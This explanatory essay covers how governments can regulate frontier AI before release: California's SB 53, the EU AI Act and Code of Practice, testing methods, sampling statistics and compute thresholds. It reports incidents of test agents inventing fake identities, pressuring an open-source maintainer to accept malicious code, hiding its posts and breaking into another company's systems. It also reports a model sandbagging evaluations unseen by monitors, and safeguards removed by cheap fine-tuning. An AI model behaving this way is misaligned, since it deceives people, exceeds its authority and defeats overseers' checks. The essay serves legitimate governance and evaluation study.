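# Regulating hazardous AI capabilities before deployment: standards, expertise, foreign comparison and speed

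## What does it mean to regulate an AI capability before deployment?

A government regulates an AI capability before deployment by trying to find out what a new AI model can do, and setting conditions on it, before the developer makes it available to outside users. This kind of regulation concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Such a model writes text and code and answers questions in almost any field, so officials cannot inspect it for one intended use, as they would a lift or a pacemaker. They look instead for hazardous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon.

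Deployment means making a model available to users outside the developer. Use by the developer's own staff is called internal deployment. Statutes need a more precise definition. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier models, usually called SB 53, treats a model as deployed once a third party can use, modify or copy it or combine it with other software, unless the third party has it mainly to develop or evaluate it. An outside laboratory can therefore test a model indefinitely without the model counting as deployed.

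### One model from training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes six stages in a model's life. The developer collects data, then pre-trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It refines the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers, then builds it into a product, releases it, and monitors and updates it afterwards. These stages overlap, and developers alternate post-training with testing until the model meets their specification. A regulator may therefore never find a point when a model is finished but nobody has used it yet.

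OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is an example of this sequence. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level of the company's own safety framework. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, after agents in one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

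By 1 September, the assessment had changed from "cannot rule out" to a finding, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the threshold. Release began two days later, 27 days after the first public warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in an OpenAI programme got access first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. Six days before the release, it had restarted a large training run that it had been holding back for later versions.

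Lawmakers can regulate at any of these points. At training, they can set a threshold based on computing power. Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts to train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. During internal use, the law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. During testing, a government can request or require access to the model. At release, SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a report on the model before or when they deploy it. They must also report a serious safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

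Staged release makes the last of these boundaries less clear. Astra's first customers received the model for use, so under California's definition, deployment appears to have begun when they got it, days before the general public had access.

### Hazard, chance of harm and safeguard

A hazardous capability is something dangerous that a model could do. The chance of harm also depends on who gets access and what they want, whether the model takes harmful steps that nobody asked for, and how well the likely targets defend themselves. Safeguards are measures that reduce that chance, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests or restricting who may log in. A regulator who doesn't distinguish between capability, chance of harm and safeguards will eventually block a capable model with good safeguards or approve a weaker one with none.

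OpenAI's account of Astra treats the model's hazard and its safeguards separately. It describes the hazard through expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. For the safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result is a probability of harm. The 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse is the failure rate of one layer of safeguards in a test that OpenAI designed. Other filters may catch what that layer misses, and real attackers try more than once.

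Before deployment, even the hazard is an estimate. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without the monitors noticing.

The form of release also matters. A developer can keep a model on its own servers and let people query it, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further in private, which can remove its safeguards without removing the hazard. The Centre for Future Generations' undated essay *Why we should regulate AI before development* cites research in which a few training examples were enough to bypass a model's safety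 mechanisms, for as little as $200.

SB 53 requires developers to set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and to describe the mitigations that follow. It separately defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition excludes information that is already publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model.

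### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

1. Voluntary access for testers: the developer may let officials or outside experts try the model before release, and may decline.
2. Published safety frameworks: the developer writes down which risks it tests for, at what thresholds, and what it will do when a model crosses one.
3. Notification: the developer must tell an authority about a model, a risk assessment or an accident, and may then carry on.
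4. Audit: an independent body checks whether the developer's claims and practices hold up.
5. Power to order corrections: an authority can make the developer fix, restrict or withdraw a model.
6. Approval: the developer may not release the model until a public authority says yes.

The US federal government relies on voluntary access to AI models before release. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, encourages developers to give the government early access but does not require it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials use a classified process to decide which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to qualify, and can then have access for up to 30 days before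 the developer releases the model to "trusted partners". The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing.

California combines published frameworks with notification, and the European Union has gone further. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can also make a provider's own commitments binding. These powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Union's published text of the article. The paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) sketched an approval system in which a developer would obtain and keep a deployment licence by demonstrating compliance with safety standards, though whether this could work for AI is disputed.

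The ranking measures legal force, not how much a government learns. Skilled testers with voluntary access may find more than an auditor who reads documents. A published framework gains legal force when a statute requires developers to follow it. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and bars them from making materially false statements about their compliance. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the leading proposals in Congress in early December included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports, with no consensus on which would survive.

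### The timing dilemma

How early to use any of these instruments is an old question. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the standard version in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). For a frontier model, the early stage is before training, when the developer can still change anything but there is no model to test. The late stage comes when businesses have built products on the model or outsiders have copied its weights.

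Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, which is largely about ways round it. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that are easy to correct, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and watching for entrenchment. He also preferred systems of many small units to those with a few very large units that depend on specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its training runs on a hundred thousand chips, is the second kind of system.

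Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has worked on a related issue that he calls the pacing problem. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he described it as technology moving faster than governance and regulation. According to his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), this leaves some problems governed by obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight.

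The two problems call for different remedies. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it still would not know what an untrained model will be able to do. A government can also address the pacing problem by slowing the technology. Phil Aroneanu of Irreplaceable, a campaign for halting frontier AI development, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation.

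The current version is the "evidence dilemma". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI changes so quickly that a premature response may entrench ineffective policies, while delay could leave society open to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues had used the term in nearly the same sense in February (Stephen Clare worked on both reports). By November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues reported that formerly hypothetical risks had been documented, with models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

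They read SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because the law makes companies produce evidence that later policy can use. That seems right, but much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, so its value depends on how well a government can check it. Disclosure also will not reveal a capability that the developer's own tests missed.

### Acting early or waiting

One reason to regulate before deployment is that some steps can't be undone. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no authority can collect the copies. A recall power like the Commission's therefore does little about a model that people have downloaded, though it works well for one they use through the developer's servers. Some harms are also irreversible. If the first accident could be an epidemic, it makes little sense to wait for it before working out what the rule should be.

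Another argument is that a model can cause harm before it is released. *Frontier AI Regulation* noted in 2023 that a model could be stolen or leaked before deployment, and so suggested licences for development as well. The Centre for Future Generations would go further and have governments define which systems are too dangerous to build. The Centre's examples, which include the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model and a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users, are mild. The events of 2026 support the argument better. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cyber tests, including an attempt to plant malicious code in an open-source project. OpenAI accepts that the risk of a model acting without authorisation also applies during internal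 development. If so, a rule that takes effect only at release would not cover some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

The first argument for waiting is that lawmakers may regulate the wrong hazard. In early 2023, when the threatening chatbot was in the news, a legislator might well have written rules about how chatbots talk to users, which would do little about a model that breaks out of browsers. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant observed that legislatures often enact binding law before anyone has reached agreement or understanding. He preferred guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards, which people can revise quickly. But when he and a colleague collected 634 such programmes for AI, they found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they would deliver what they promised.

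Delay also has drawbacks. The abilities that make Astra dangerous also help defenders find and repair flaws, and OpenAI expected its safeguards to slow some legitimate defensive work. The Trump administration opens its June order with the economic version of this argument, refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Astra's release weakens the argument a little, because it shows that a developer can give some users access before others. Semafor reported that OpenAI limited the model to businesses at first so that they could address vulnerabilities.

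An early rule can also protect the large firms it was meant to restrain, because tests, paperwork and lawyers cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost OpenAI or Google. California responded by placing the heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. In the same act, the legislature conceded that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that it may then have to legislate again.

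Some forms of pre-deployment regulation are easier to undo than others. A legislature can easily repeal a duty to publish test results if the tests turn out to measure the wrong thing. A licensing office is harder to undo, because it acquires staff, procedures and licence-holders who benefit from keeping competitors out. Collingridge's advice to prefer correctable decisions applies to regulation as well as to the technology. It favours early action when a developer is about to do something irrevocable, above all publishing a model's weights, and more patience when the developer could switch off access the same day.

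## How can a regulator identify hazards it has not yet seen?

To act early, a regulator has to know what to look for, but the worst hazards may come from abilities that no earlier model had. Its officials can work out how an attack would proceed, test models for the skills it requires, extrapolate from past progress, ask experts to forecast, and collect reports of past incidents. These methods have recently produced estimates both too high and too low. In biology, forecasters expected AI to help laboratory novices far more than a trial then found. In hacking, two 2026 models exceeded the trend that the UK government's testers had estimated only months before.

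### Threat modelling

A threat model sets out who might cause a harm, by which steps, and which of those steps an AI model makes easier. Suppose someone without training wants to produce a dangerous virus. They need materials and a laboratory, and they have to grow cells, assemble DNA and notice when something has gone wrong. A model that recites textbook facts offers them little beyond what a search engine does, but one that can tell from a photograph why the cells are dying replaces a trained colleague. Evaluators should therefore test for that ability, and developers should put safeguards around it.

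Officials can do this kind of reasoning years ahead, because it doesn't require a model to test. But they will miss any route they did not imagine, and they can be wrong about who the attacker is. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) open internet access during hacking tests, because a capable human attacker would have it. Some agents used it to try to deceive real people. AISI admits in its *Incident Report* that it had not anticipated this. It had been measuring how much a model could help a human criminal, but in these tests the agents were the attackers and no criminal was involved.

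### Tests of precursor abilities

Once an attack has been broken into steps in a threat model, evaluators can test an AI model on individual steps long before it can carry out the whole attack. In cybersecurity they often use "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks of this kind. A year later, according to a summary of AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a new model from the US developer Anthropic succeeded on 73% of them.

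Real attackers have to combine such skills, so the institute also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network that an attacker can take over completely in 32 steps, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. These averages give earlier warning than a pass-or-fail test, which would have recorded only that Opus 4.6 failed, not that it completed half the steps on average.

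AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested later, finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. That increase could easily be chance. The newer version also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is harder to dismiss because no model had solved it before. The developer had not announced a new model. An official who tests one version and then clears the model by name may therefore clear a more capable version than the one they tested.

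These ranges are small networks without active defenders, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside. Solving one shows that a model can plan and carry out a long attack, but not that it could do so against a bank with a security team. The institute is now adding active defences to its ranges to narrow that gap.

In biology, the gap between a test of precursor abilities and the real task is wider. AI helps beginners a great deal on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on problems such as troubleshooting virology experiments. With AI models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts working without AI were available for four of the question sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of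 them.

The results were different in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 only the internet. The main endpoint was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant.

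AI did seem to help with parts of the work. Participants who had it were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, but the 95% credible interval (0.74 to 2.62) includes no effect. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

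This result does not rule out that AI gives novices dangerous help. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested models that are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. A regulator can still learn from the trial that a high score on biology questions does not translate directly into skill at the bench, so someone has to measure that skill separately. Doing so takes months, and developers have released new models by the time the results are out.

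### Extrapolating a trend

If evaluators have tested several generations of models in the same way, they can estimate when a later one will reach a dangerous level. AISI measures a model's hacking ability by its "time horizon", which is the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to do it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks, which are self-contained hacking problems, and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It calculates the time horizon from the model's success rate across all the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date.

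In November 2025 this curve had a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026, AISI's estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over a year, the time horizon grows 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second, so a regulator who planned on the November figure would have expected less than half the growth. Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said in May that it could not yet tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

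The February estimate was a reasonable reading of the evidence. Leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and data on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Even so, new models overtook the estimate within a few months.

The newest models, which worry regulators most, have also reached the limit of what the test can measure. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though the institute limited it to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that the institute can no longer calculate a time horizon.

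The institute warns that its trend does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how AI would perform against real, defended systems. Even an accurate trend in hacking would not reveal a different kind of hazard that nobody has been tracking over time.

### Asking experts

Many questions have no data series to extrapolate, but a regulator can still use a structured forecast. Organisers ask several people separately for a number or a probability, on a question that will have a definite answer by a set date. They combine the answers and later score them against what happened. The scores give the regulator a record of whose judgement has been good, which makes this more useful than a panel of eminent people stating their concerns.

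Subject-matter experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, made such a forecast for the biology trial. They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no measurable difference. The researchers had assumed even higher rates, 18.8% and 40.4%, when they decided how many people to recruit, so the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect.

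One missed forecast is weak evidence about forecasting in general, although Hong and colleagues note that forecasters in social science also tend to overestimate the effects of interventions. A more basic limit is that someone has to think of the question. If nobody asks whether an agent will invent false identities to get its code approved, no forecaster will estimate the probability. Open-ended interviews with hackers, virologists and others who know the obstacles in their field can help identify such possibilities, but their answers are harder to score.

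### Incidents and near misses

Accident reports can reveal hazards that nobody had imagined, but only after something has gone wrong. That is tolerable for small accidents but not for a catastrophe, so regulators also want reports of near misses, in which luck or vigilance prevented harm.

AISI's tests in July 2026 produced a clear near miss. Between 25 and 28 July, agents built on seven models attempted a hacking challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took the 19 unsanctioned actions already mentioned, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused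 the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

Nobody was watching the tests as they ran, so the institute found out only when a general security alert picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff had shut everything down about an hour later, but by then agents had been misbehaving for up to three days. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute has since searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, which was possible only because it had kept them.

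The same month, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests went further and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Based on its own case and those that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported, AISI sees a shift in where harm comes from. Harm may arise when people misuse a released model, but also when agents exceed their authority during internal research.

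The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities* points out similarities between the British incident and earlier ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the earlier incidents, developers had tuned models without safety measures to score well on hacking tests, and the models gained internet access during testing. In the British case, AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' misuse filters. No customer asked for what the agents did, and no release was involved, but outsiders were at risk in both July incidents. Tests can therefore be hazardous themselves, whoever runs them. AISI has decided to monitor tests in real time, restrict network access, and check beforehand that the agent can solve the task in the intended way.

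A report also has to reach someone who can act on it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) gives the example of a jailbreak against one company's model that also works on its competitors' models before any company's internal review has caught up. Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse that would pass each report to a standing group of specialists, for instance in cyber defence or biosecurity, with a plan agreed in advance. The clearinghouse would revise its reporting form at least once a year, and immediately when a new kind of hazard appears, because people who fill in a form with fixed categories tend to report what fits them. Nobody has tried this design. Mehta points out that neither of the two US agencies he has in mind, CAISI (the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models) and the Bureau of Industry and Security, has a mandate to require such reports.

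### The procedure in the EU Code

The European Union asks developers to use all of these methods together. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure. Developers of the most capable models can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign must complete the whole process before they put a model on the EU market and, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, again before a significant update.

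A developer starts by listing risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to consider information about similar models, serious incidents and near misses, and anything relevant that the EU AI Office or its scientific panel has communicated. For each risk, it then examines whether the risk grows with the model's abilities or number of users, whether it could spread faster than anyone can respond, and whether anyone could undo the damage. It also looks at where the risk might come from, which could be the model's abilities, its tendencies, or its surroundings, such as access to tools or weak security. It uses this analysis to decide which risks are "systemic", meaning roughly that they arise from the most advanced capabilities and could do significant harm across the EU.

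Whatever the developer concludes, it has to include four risks that the Code names:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do

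For every risk it has identified, the developer writes scenarios, gathers outside evidence such as trend forecasts and expert interviews, tests the model, and works out how the harm could come about. The Code calls this last step "risk modelling" instead of "threat modelling", because the latter has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity. The developer then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached so far, and give its assumptions. Those estimates go to the AI Office, which could in time compare them with what happened and learn which developers forecast well.

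The four named risks prevent a developer from overlooking the obvious ones, and the open list leaves room for others. The Code also requires some open-ended testing, in which evaluators explore a model for unexpected behaviour without a fixed set of questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' own safety frameworks against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the median score for risk identification as a whole was 16%. The scores cover only written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice, but a regulator can hold a company only to what it has committed to.

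The weakness of the Code's procedure is that the developer carries it out. The developer decides how many scenarios are "appropriate" and how detailed they should be, so a company that would rather not find a new hazard can write a short list that still appears to comply. The AI Office can ask questions, but it needs staff who can tell whether the search was thorough or just neatly presented.

### What a limited test can prove

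Evaluators who test for the right behaviour can still miss it if it is rare and they run too few tests. If a model shows the behaviour in a fraction p of runs, evaluators have a 1 − p chance of missing it in one run and a (1 − p)^n chance of missing it in all of n independent runs. Their chance of seeing it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

AISI's July tests consisted of 122 runs, so they had only about an 11% chance of revealing a behaviour that occurs in 1 run in 1,000. The table gives other cases, including one for the 43 runs that used Mythos 5.

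| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 43 runs | Chance of seeing it in 122 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 99% | over 99.9% | about 30 |
| 1 run in 100 | 35% | 71% | about 300 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 4% | 11% | about 3,000 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 0.4% | 1% | about 30,000 |

A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs will occur about a thousand times if customers run the model a million times. A developer can therefore test a model honestly, find nothing, and see the behaviour within hours of release.

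The 122 runs were also spread over seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, Mythos 5 had 43, and the other five shared the remaining 44, or about nine each. The institute recorded no unsanctioned actions by those five models, but with so few runs this is very weak evidence that they are better behaved. Even if Mythos 5 had taken no unsanctioned actions in its 43 runs, that would have ruled out only a rate above about 7% of runs, at the usual 95% confidence.

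AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, which is much more often than 1 in 1,000. That should not be treated as the model's normal rate, partly because the formula assumes independent runs and these runs affected each other. One agent left accounts, files and instructions in public places, and agents in later runs found and used them. AISI says that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours, most of them from a single line of activity. Runs that influence each other, or that share a flaw in the set-up, provide less information than the same number of independent runs. In the extreme case in which all 122 runs were bound to turn out the same way, they would provide no more information than one run, and the chance of catching the 1-in-1,000 behaviour would fall from 11% to 0.1%.

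The set-up mattered too. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. Very hard or impossible tasks seem to make models more likely to overstep their limits, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Evaluators who cannot do 3,000 runs can therefore design a task that makes the bad behaviour more likely, and find in 50 runs what would take thousands in ordinary use. However, the rate they measure will no longer describe ordinary use.

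So a positive result supports a stronger conclusion than a negative one. AISI could say after July that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and no number of later negative results will change that. A negative result is evidence only about how rare the behaviour is under the test conditions.

### When a model can do more than it shows

The calculation also assumes that the test gives the model a fair chance to show what it can do. Evaluators call the failure to do this under-elicitation. AISI deliberately accepts some under-elicitation by setting a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. On its cyber ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably still improve with more.

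People also get less out of a model than it can give. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using AI. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants who had AI never gave it an image. A regulator therefore needs to measure both what a typical user gets from a model and what a skilled and determined user could get. The first measurement is closer to today's risk, but the second is a better guide to next year's, because people learn and because someone may build a tool that does the skilled part for them.

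Evaluators counter under-elicitation by giving the model more computing time and better tools, training it further on the task, and testing a version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, developers should do this at least as skilfully as the attackers in their scenarios would. The Code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and requires a safety margin in case the tests miss something.

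A model that recognises a test is harder to evaluate. It may behave well because it is being tested, or deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when testers pushed it to, could underperform without its monitors noticing, so sandbagging is a practical concern. Where evaluators have access to the reasoning a model writes before it acts, they read it for signs that the model suspects a test. They can also train the model to do its best at a task, to bring out an ability it has been holding back.

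The written reasoning can be confusing, as it was in the July runs. iTnews reports that one Mythos 5 agent considered whether its surroundings were real and decided that GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, probably was. It nevertheless seems to have treated the project's developers as characters in the exercise, though AISI calls the evidence for this mixed. If the agent did mistake real people for part of a test, then a model's belief that it is being tested can make it more dangerous as well as better behaved.

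Evaluators can make a test harder for a model to recognise by making it more realistic, with real websites, live internet access and tasks like those customers set. But this realism also exposed real people to deception by the July agents. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, whereas before they could grant it by default. This makes accidents less likely but may also make the tests easier for a model to recognise.

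## Which unreleased models should a rule cover?

Thorough testing takes weeks of skilled work, so a regulator can't do it for every model that every company trains. A rule therefore needs a trigger, a criterion that determines which models it applies to (its covered models). The trigger has to work before anyone knows what a model can do, because otherwise officials would have to test every model to find out which ones to test. Developers also need to plan for their duties, which is hard if they learn of them a week before launch.

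California put similar requirements into SB 53. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. It should prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

Current laws and proposals use four criteria to decide which models to cover: the amount of computation used in training, the cost of that computation, the developer's revenue, and the model's measured ability. Officials can check the first three without testing the model, but these are only indirect signs of danger. Ability is a more direct sign, but measuring it requires a working model.

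### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act places heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The legal criterion is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these before training, so the Act adds a presumption based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out to train a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

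California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 computing operations. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes as well as the original training run. It also includes operations that a developer intends to use, so the law applies from the start of training.

For a language model, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text. About two of them go into predicting the next token and four into working out how to adjust the parameters. So:

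compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many large models leave most of their parameters idle when processing a token, and the ones they use are called active. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, each training token takes 6 × 49 billion = 294 billion operations. The model therefore crosses the EU threshold at about 34 trillion tokens and California's threshold of 10^26 operations at about 340 trillion. The example does not describe a particular model, but 34 trillion tokens is a realistic amount. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include calculations for two small models trained on 36 trillion tokens. To reach 10^26, a developer would probably build a larger model rather than find ten times as much text.

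A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second, and the Commission assumes that developers achieve half that speed. At this rate, 100,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over two days and 10^26 in about 23 days.

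Developers know roughly how much compute a model will take before they start, because reserving 100,000 chips requires planning. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations or of learning that it will. The guidelines call for an estimate before the main training run, so the Commission can learn about a model before it is trained. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used slightly more than 10^25.

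The presumption can be wrong, and the AI Act allows corrections in both directions. A developer can argue that its model does not have high-impact capabilities, for example by submitting actual or forecast benchmark results. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not exempt a model for having good safeguards, because developers of covered models must provide safeguards anyway. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In California, 10^26 is part of the definition of a frontier model, and SB 53 contains no procedure for adding a dangerous smaller model or exempting a harmless larger one.

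*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, calls compute the best proxy available before deployment. Compute tracks cost, so it directs regulation at companies with large resources. Outsiders can also check it without seeing a developer's secrets, by comparing the estimate from parameters and tokens with the one from hardware, and by investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Detecting an undeclared training run is harder. Cloud companies have data that would help, but Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand it.

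### Where compute misleads

Compute predicts a model's average performance over many tasks better than its performance on any one task. This is a serious weakness when deciding which models a rule should cover, because a regulator worried about hacking cares about a few specific tasks rather than the average.

Reinforcement learning makes this weakness of compute thresholds worse. A model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts, which can improve particular skills a lot with comparatively little compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training to improve its reasoning. The EU and California both count the operations used in this training but give them no extra weight, although each may add far more to a hazardous skill than an operation used to learn from general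 text.

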